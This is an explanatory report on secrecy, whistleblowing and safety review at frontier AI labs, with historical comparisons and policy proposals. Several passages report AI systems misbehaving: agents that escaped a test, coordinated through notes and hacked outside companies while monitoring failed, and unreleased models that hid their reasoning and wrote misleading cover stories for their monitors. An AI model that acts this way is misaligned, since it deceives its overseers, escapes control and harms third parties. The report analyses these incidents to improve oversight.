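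When a lab keeps a model to itself, usually only employees can notice its hazards, and if the lab divides employees into compartments, each sees only part of what the model does. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems can also change continuously, because a lab doesn't have to keep them stable for customers. An employee who reviewed a system last month may therefore know little about the current version. One AI system may also call on other systems or change the code they depend on, so a hazard could arise from a combination of systems that no single team manages.

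In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after passing notes to one another for months. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The same year, Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the safety monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the safety tests labs publish may not represent how they actually use their models.

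These reports show that a model can do serious harm before its release. Nothing in them suggests that compartmentalization caused the incidents, and both companies disclosed them.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

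Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said it might hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

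Worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two companies with thousands of staff. But those who replied did not dispute the central claim that the unreleased models are hard to make safe. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude also leaves little doubt that the labs have very capable models they haven't released.

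If executives really are out of touch, secrecy between teams is unlikely to be the cause, because executives usually have the widest access to information. They may hear only summaries of problems, or weigh the same facts differently from the people who run the tests. Secrecy matters more when an employee thinks the executives are wrong, because the employee can't show the evidence to an outside expert, and the public can't judge any warning the employee gives.

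AI researchers had expected labs to hold models back, though mainly for other reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that companies would differ. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader question of whether companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.

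In 12 interviews, participants said a lab would keep such a model to itself to protect its lead over competitors, the most common reason given. Participants in ten interviews cited the shortage of computing power, since serving customers leaves a lab with less for its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Concern about the technology spreading to others came up in only six interviews. The need for revenue and investment came up in ten as a reason to release models.

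Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, so the split is weak evidence about the whole field. Field and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. Still, a lab's reasons for keeping a model internal matter for safety. A lab that does so because it can't control the model has a motive to look for hazards in it. If the lab keeps the model because it speeds up research, it loses some of that advantage with every week it spends looking for hazards. The same company may have both reasons.

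### Secrecy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The closest case of AI safety researchers working in secret is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to prevent catastrophe from AI systems more intelligent than people. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would no longer publish most of its results by default. Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

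Soares gave several reasons for keeping research inside the institute by default. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and a better understanding might help other people build powerful AI sooner. Researchers who worried about this tended to shy away from promising ideas until they had thought through the dangers. Under the policy, they could follow an idea first and consider its risks later, and they would spend less time explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

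These reasons had nothing to do with profit, and the one about shying away from ideas implies that secrecy helps researchers think clearly. But the policy also cut the researchers off from most of the people who could have told them an idea was wrong.

In December 2020 the institute reported that the research program it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in the program to make it their main effort. In January 2024 the institute, which had kept most of its findings private, said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

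Ambitious research often fails in the open too, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. Outside critics might have spotted the dead end earlier, or they might have had nothing useful to add. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders can't easily tell which is more likely, and other researchers can't learn much from what went wrong.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) until 2017, described its internal secrecy in a 2021 essay, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organization.) According to Taylor, the institute told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their work instead, and the executive could put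 people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that open discussion could make it arrive sooner.

Taylor wrote of having a severe mental health crisis in 2017 and believed that conditions in and around the institute had contributed to it. The conditions Taylor described included secrecy, the belief that AI might soon destroy the world, and pressure to agree with the institute's leaders.

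Some of the many replies to the essay proposed other causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that it left out the influence of a separate social circle Taylor had belonged to. Both accounts have limits, since Alexander had not worked at the institute and Taylor was describing events from four years earlier. Serious mental illness occurs in every line of work, so one person's experience can't establish what a workplace caused.

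Taylor's account of the rule about colleagues is useful whatever caused the crisis. It describes a period before the 2018 announcement and a stricter form of secrecy than a policy of not publishing. A rule against asking is more restrictive than an access list because employees can't find out who might have the information they need. The rule also imposes secrecy between colleagues, which Slepian et al. linked to greater isolation.

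The executive who connected people was meant to make up for the ban on asking. Like the reviewer who can see every project, the executive had to recognize which projects were relevant to each other to do this well. Two researchers talking over lunch might have noticed a connection the executive missed, particularly if it depended on a technical detail that neither had thought worth reporting.

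## Raising safety concerns at AI labs

MIRI's rules limited what its researchers could ask each other. At frontier labs, the best-documented disputes are about what employees may tell outsiders, and most took place at OpenAI. That may be because of how OpenAI treats its staff, or because reporters watch it more closely than they watch its rivals.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, quit in May 2024. According to *OpenAI exodus*, a commentary on that month's departures, Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI was neglecting safety and had not given the team the computing power it had promised.

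Few people who left were so blunt, and Kelsey Piper soon reported one reason in Vox. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

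Unlike an ordinary NDA, which protects particular information, this agreement also covered true criticism that relied on no secret information. The usual arguments for secrecy, such as the risk of theft or misuse, could not justify that restriction.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that allowed it. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel earned shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticizing the company. The threat of losing shares could have silenced people even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out.

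### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The signatories argued that labs know much more than the public about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from sharing that knowledge. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many risks of AI are not yet regulated.

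VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced the letter, which asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee had earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- They would let employees raise such concerns in public, provided the employees protected trade secrets.
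- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept. The employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and if the employee was wrong, nobody could make the information secret again. But without this commitment, an employee whose evidence is a trade secret has nowhere else to take a concern if the board and the regulators do nothing.

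Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. A company hotline can work well for reporting problems that executives don't know about, but it is less useful to someone whose concern is about the executives themselves.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and since January 2026 a California law has protected some lab employees who report serious risks. But OpenAI still controlled what its current staff could publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left in October 2024, cited constraints on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

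### The dismissals of October 2026

After OpenAI revealed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, it asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

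On September 1, the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Later in September, the company's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

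OpenAI suspected three employees of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. It reportedly found that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a set time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company dismissed all three, and the *Journal* broke the news on October 1. That day, OpenAI told CBS News that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

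On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and OpenAI responded the next day. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes both positions.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Each broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once | The stated reasons were pretexts for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders |
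| Sharing with outsiders | The violations went beyond work with the outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company |
| Effect on colleagues | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Colleagues are now afraid to speak |
| Outside evaluators | The company still intends to bring them in | The company may use the dismissals to end or limit METR's work |

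The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models' behavior open to human monitoring, to keep working with outside evaluators and to let its safety staff talk openly with those at other organizations. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations.

Each of the three described a different reason for dismissal. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had put nothing in writing. Balesni said the exit call included the explanation that the company had lost trust because of too much communication with outside safety organizations. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.

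If Wang is right, OpenAI was careless about access to an executive's inbox and then strict with the person who had it. But the published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI objected to the unneeded access itself or to misuse of it.

### Unclear limits on talking to evaluators

Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". A technical contact can't just hand over a fixed set of documents, because an investigator's questions depend on the previous answers. If an evaluator asks why a company's monitoring did not catch its agents, an honest answer might describe how the company's computers are connected. The contact must decide whether that information is part of the investigation or a secret.

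Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. But nobody has said publicly whether that information went to METR, Greenblatt or anyone else.

When the limits are vague, a cautious contact will withhold anything doubtful, and the evaluator may miss the cause of the accident. A more open contact may misjudge what the company considers sensitive. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni could have done so in good faith and still left in a detail that the security team wanted to protect. OpenAI could then be certain that confidential information had got out, while the researchers were certain that they had shared none.

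The article about Astra involves a harder problem. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is planning something it shouldn't. If a new design makes that reasoning less visible, outsiders would need to know something about a valuable invention to judge the danger. Buck and Anders thought that labs' technical inventions had so far mattered least for safety, but this one may be an exception. The three researchers deny being the article's source.

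OpenAI had good reasons to investigate. Staff had found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room that same month, and ignoring a suspected leak of model designs invites more leaks. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but these make such an inquiry difficult because they delete both evidence of guilt and evidence that could clear an innocent person.

The way a company enforces a rule still affects how widely fear spreads. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when. A colleague who hears this can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid all of them, including those the company wants. OpenAI could have told its staff which rule each person broke, using an invented example if necessary to avoid repeating any secret. Checking personal phones may also deter employees from contacts that the rules allow.

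### What the public record leaves open

No public document shows what the three shared or what they had permission to share. METR might know whether Korbak's messages to it were unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked, was one of the two groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in. That makes contact with Redwood's staff less surprising, but permission to see those records would not have covered Astra's design.

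In a letter that Constantin describes, 20 House Democrats asked Altman on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply. The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", so they had already formed a view.

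The lawmakers also raised a case that may be more relevant to safety. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the executives heard the warning and put the schedule first, so neither secrecy nor fear had kept it from reaching them.

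OpenAI had dismissed safety-minded employees before, in disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a harmless brainstorming paper sent to three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that he also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for giving the board a memo about weak security, and had told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

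These cases could mean that OpenAI looks for pretexts to remove its critics. They could also mean that some critics break rules, as some other employees do, and that reporters write about a dismissal only when the person had criticized the company. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator would need records that only OpenAI has, showing what happens to employees who commit similar violations but have never raised a safety concern. If OpenAI dismissed five out of five critics for such violations but only one in five other employees, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. The critics' complaint would be much weaker if the company dismissed nearly everyone in both groups.

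### Lab employees who speak openly

Many lab employees criticize the industry in public. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the October letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for this idea. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

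Two years earlier, "Right to Warn" had 13 signers, nearly half of them anonymous. The growth since then is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear silences lab staff in general, but the two letters asked for different things. The 2024 letter accused AI companies of silencing their employees. The 2026 letter called for an industry-wide slowdown, which some of the companies' executives also favored, so signing it was probably safer. A company would also find it much harder to punish 1,000 people than 13.

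Neither letter required anyone to reveal a secret. An employee can write that AI development is moving too fast without mentioning any test results. Secrecy rules restrict the evidence behind such an opinion more than the opinion itself, so readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how much to trust the employee. Coxon's colleagues made this easier, because several insiders with access to similar information are more convincing than one. But they may all have relied on the same few facts, and outsiders can't check that either.

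Some researchers also have unusual power over their employers. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that labs let researchers argue about AI fairly freely on social media. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped persuade the company to support regulation. It is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved, because OpenAI's spokesperson credited its policies mainly to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and political pressure on the company was also growing.

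Losing a job would hurt most lab employees more than it would hurt a researcher whom three other labs want to hire. A program manager, security analyst or contractor is easier to replace, and an employee on an H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Yet these people may see hazards that sought-after researchers don't, such as a fault in the system that records what a model does.

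High pay can also make people more cautious. Someone who has already sold company shares worth millions can leave at any time, but someone who will receive such shares over the next three years has a strong reason not to upset anyone. The prospect of those shares could keep an employee quiet even without the kind of exit agreement OpenAI abandoned.

Expertise did not protect Korbak and Balesni either. Their dismissals may have had a large effect on everyone except the researchers with the most job offers. The evidence that colleagues became afraid comes mainly from the three themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic kept talking to reporters after October, as shown by the more than two dozen sources for Mills's November article in Axios. Such reporting normally relies on anonymous sources, but their anonymity suggests that many people who would sign a general letter still won't put their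 names to an account of what their employer's models do.

### Which disclosures the law protects

The October dispute was partly about the word "whistleblower". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California law generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock added that the dismissals could still have been wrong.

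California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and contains specific protections for lab employees. Other laws cover more people or more kinds of wrongdoing.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or fix the problem |
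| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | A suspected violation of law | Government, law enforcement, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
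| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including former staff and contractors | Violations of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Internal channels, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody. For SB 53 to protect an employee who had warned about poor monitoring beforehand, the employee would have needed reasonable grounds to think that the poor monitoring could lead to harm on that scale, or that the company was violating the law, for example by not following its own published safety framework.

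An employee with only half the facts may find it hard to meet the law's standard of reasonable grounds, even though it requires less than proof. For the engineer whose model switches off its logging tool, the fact that would turn a vague worry into reasonable grounds is restricted to another team. SB 53 also would not clearly protect the engineer for asking that team about it, unless someone there had the authority to investigate. The engineer's safest course is to report to a manager or to the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The company must then update the employee every month on its response, which partly addresses the common belief that reporting is useless.

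These limits don't settle whether the three OpenAI employees were protected. Their conversations with Greenblatt probably weren't, and Korbak's work with METR was an assignment, not whistleblowing. But if the three had also reported qualifying dangers to managers, SB 53 would forbid OpenAI to dismiss them for doing so. In a lawsuit over such a dismissal, the employee must first show that the report contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That rule would matter if the employee had committed a genuine violation and the company also wanted to get rid of a critic.

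The EU directive goes further than the American laws because it can protect people who go public. Usually they must first have reported to the authorities and seen no adequate action within a few months, but they may go public at once if they have good reason to expect an imminent danger to the public. This protection resembles the last of the "Right to Warn" commitments. However, the directive covers only violations of particular laws, and a dangerous model may not violate any.

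DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, which is outside the EU and has its own whistleblower law. Under that law, a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as telling a regulator about a danger to health or safety. DeepMind staff may therefore have more freedom to report a hazard than their contracts suggest, though not more freedom to criticize the company in general.

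US federal law offers less protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't prevent their employer from firing them. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers or security flaws to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, even if no law forbids the conduct. Companies would not be able to use contracts to waive this protection. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect someone who took the same information to METR or a newspaper on their own initiative.

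There is no good public data on how many lab employees know any of this. SB 53 requires labs to notify covered employees of their rights, but employees may not know whether they are covered, since that depends on whether their job includes managing certain risks. A researcher who trains models and sometimes runs safety tests could reasonably read the definition either way.

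## Ways to limit access to secrets without weakening safety review

A lab can protect its secrets without forbidding colleagues to discuss hazards. In 1943, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, disagreed about how to do this.

### The compromise at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know what their own job required and nothing else. He later called this compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Oppenheimer thought Los Alamos could not design a bomb that way, because nobody could tell in advance whose knowledge would solve a problem.

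Groves reluctantly made an exception for Los Alamos to his rules against sharing information between groups. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave arriving scientists a course of lectures on what was then known about the bomb. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists from different groups heard about each other's progress and problems.

In return for open discussion inside the laboratory, the scientists accepted strict limits on outside communication. Censors read their mail, and they needed permission to exchange information with other sites. These limits kept workers at Oak Ridge from learning what physicists at Los Alamos understood about the danger of uranium in water. The open discussion was also mainly for people with scientific training, so the soldiers who ran the punched-card machines at first knew nothing about the purpose of their work.

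Los Alamos tested a bomb 27 months after it opened, but it is hard to say how much the colloquium helped because no other laboratory attempted the same job under strict compartments. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest bomb design, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion within weeks. Scientists who already understood each other's problems could probably switch to new ones faster.

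### Klaus Fuchs

The most serious objection to the compromise is that one of the scientists inside the fence at Los Alamos was a Soviet spy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, arrived in August 1944 and gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Historians commonly estimate that espionage helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb a year or two sooner.

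Strict compartments would not have kept Fuchs from the most valuable secret, because his job was to work on the theory of implosion. Another spy, David Greenglass, was a machinist who made parts for implosion experiments. He probably had no right to attend the colloquium, but he still passed on sketches of the parts.

Compartments might have reduced how much Fuchs could give away, though. Before Los Alamos, he worked in New York on one method of separating uranium, under much stricter rules. He told the Soviets about that method too, but apparently did not know where the plant would be. At Los Alamos, he could learn about parts of the bomb that other groups were designing.

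Better vetting would have done more than either set of rules. Fuchs had been an active communist in Germany, but the British authorities cleared him, and Groves relied on their clearance.

The Fuchs case shows that open discussion increases what a single traitor can take, but not that Los Alamos would have done better without it. For an AI lab, it is a stronger argument against open discussion of training methods than of hazards. Fuchs handed over pages of technical description, whereas a valuable training method might fit in one line that an employee could memorize. But a weekly meeting about strange model behavior doesn't have to reveal the method.

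### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, made a broader case for openness in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo expects the first company to build such a system to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and the government possibly shutting them down. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously. The executives and officials would hesitate to consult outside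 experts, because each one might leak.

He thinks this group would probably get it wrong. Developers can notice and fix many faults in an AI system, but some faults could lead the system to hide them. If the system has broad permissions and is more capable than its developers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Even if the system were safe, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power.

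Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out through spying. He says the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is nearly right, although in 1944 the secretary of war told a handful of congressional leaders about the project so that they would fund it.

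He does not want companies to publish their weights. His compromise is that the public should know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists should be able to study them and criticize the company's safety case, its written argument that a system is safe enough to use. His suggestions include:

- a public list of the company's best internal test scores, once its models pass a set level
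- monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers to every model the company uses internally
- permission for employees to criticize the safety case in public without prior approval

The main objection is that all this would speed up competitors. Even if China's spies already know a lab's secrets, other American companies probably don't. Published scores would show them which research is working and help them raise money to copy it. Competitors could also train their own models on the answers that outside researchers collect. Also, if one researcher in 1,000 had bad intentions, a group of 10,000 would include about ten of them.

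Monitoring would reduce the last risk, because the company could limit each researcher's use and check for suspicious requests. The effect on competitors is harder to settle. Suppose a lab has a six-month lead, and openness would cut it to four. Kokotajlo would prefer four months with thousands of people looking for faults to six months with a few dozen. A critic could answer that the lab needs the two lost months to fix what those people find. The choice depends on how much openness speeds up rivals and whether a lab with a longer lead would spend the extra time on safety. Neither is known. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusions and is even less confident in his proposals.

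### Sorting information by the harm it could do

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all of a lab's secrets alike. A lab could instead grade them by the damage their disclosure could cause, as the US government does with classified information. *Executive Order 13526* sets three levels, which are "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage".

Model weights would get the strictest protection. This would barely weaken safety review, because hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to judge a hazard. Training methods would come next, with a short list of people allowed to see each one. Most incident reports, which describe what a model did wrong, could go to all technical staff. For the model that switches off its logging tool, the engineer could learn from a report that the fault began with last week's training change, without learning what the change was.

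Labs have already published some information of this kind. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. A rival could learn from this which failures to look for without learning how to train the model.

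Incident reports pose a security risk because they may contain clues to the method behind a failure, and a reader can combine several clues. Some reports, such as one with instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, also belong in a stricter category. Someone therefore has to edit each report and may remove details that another team needs.

### Reviewers who can see across compartments

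Some hazards arise only from a combination of two restricted facts, so at least one person has to be allowed to know both. In the earlier probability model, adding one such reviewer halved the chance of missing a hazard, but only because the reviewer was assumed to spot half of the hidden links. A real reviewer would struggle to do that by reading everything, because a lab with 200 restricted projects has 19,900 possible pairs. It would be more practical for teams to send the reviewer any behavior they can't explain, so the reviewer can look for a cause in other projects.

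The evidence for this option consists of individual cases. Segrè found the hazard at Oak Ridge because he knew the physics and then saw the tanks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Neither case shows how often a reviewer would find nothing.

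Letting a safety reviewer see a secret adds little to the risk that it will leak. If ten people know a secret and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking it, adding the reviewer raises the yearly risk from about 1.0 to 1.1 percent. But a reviewer with access to all of the lab's secrets could leak them all at once, which makes the reviewer an obvious target for a spy. The lab can reduce that danger by recording what the reviewer opens and preventing bulk copying.

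### Named recipients and written rules

Someone worried about a restricted project needs to know whom they are allowed to tell. The lab can name several people with access to every project, at least one of whom should not report to the executives who approved the work. American intelligence agencies use inspectors general for this purpose, with mixed results, as the 2019 complaint about Ukraine showed. Naming a few people adds little security risk because the lab can vet them thoroughly, but it would accomplish little if they had no power to stop the work.

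Employees who work with outside evaluators need a different kind of rule. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 showed the danger of vague limits. A written rule could list what an employee may always share, what they must first check with a named person, and what they may never share. It should also set a deadline for answering questions, because a three-week wait for permission can use up most of an evaluator's time on a short assignment.

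Nobody has tested whether rules that list what employees must keep secret increase useful disclosure. Such rules would help the lab's security team, which could point to a specific line when someone breaks them. The main drawback is that an employee could follow the rules exactly and still reveal something sensitive that nobody had thought to list.

### Dissent, expiry dates and support for staff

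A closed group can assign one of its members to argue against a plan. Experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001 suggest that someone who really disagrees prompts more original thinking in others than someone who only plays the part. A lab would therefore do better to pick someone who already doubts the plan and give them time to look for evidence.

Assigning a critic who already has access adds almost no security risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues inside the project checked this by calculation. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments over advanced AI, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". An assigned critic will have more trouble changing minds if no calculation can settle the question.

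Expiry dates limit how long a secret stays restricted. Under *Executive Order 13526*, officials must set a date or event for declassification when they classify something. If they can't identify an earlier one, the normal limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. AI methods lose their value much faster. A lab that restricts 100 projects a year has 500 to guard after five years if it never lifts a restriction, but never more than about 100 if each restriction lapses after a year. It can guard the smaller number better.

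Some methods will still be valuable after a year, so managers need a way to extend a restriction by giving a written reason. Expiry dates also do little for urgent hazards, or for staff who have made up their minds by the time a fact is released.

Counselors cleared to hear secrets could help people who can't discuss their work with an ordinary therapist. They might be most useful where colleagues can't talk to each other, since Slepian and colleagues linked that kind of secrecy to greater isolation. But no study shows that counseling improves judgments about hazards, and the average effect of secrecy on stress was small. The best reason to offer counseling is that it may help a few people a great deal. The lab would have to keep counseling records from its security team, or employees would avoid the service for fear of losing their access. Offering the service also means that one or two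 more people may hear secrets.

Managers can also explain why a restriction exists. At Chernobyl, staff who didn't know the reason for a rule couldn't judge how much it mattered. An employee who knows that a rule protects a training method can work out that it doesn't forbid reporting a broken alarm. Sometimes the full reason would reveal the secret, but a general one, such as "a competitor could copy this in a week", is usually safe to share.

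### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with access similar to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

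Outsiders also had little freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard NDA, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The stated aim was to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

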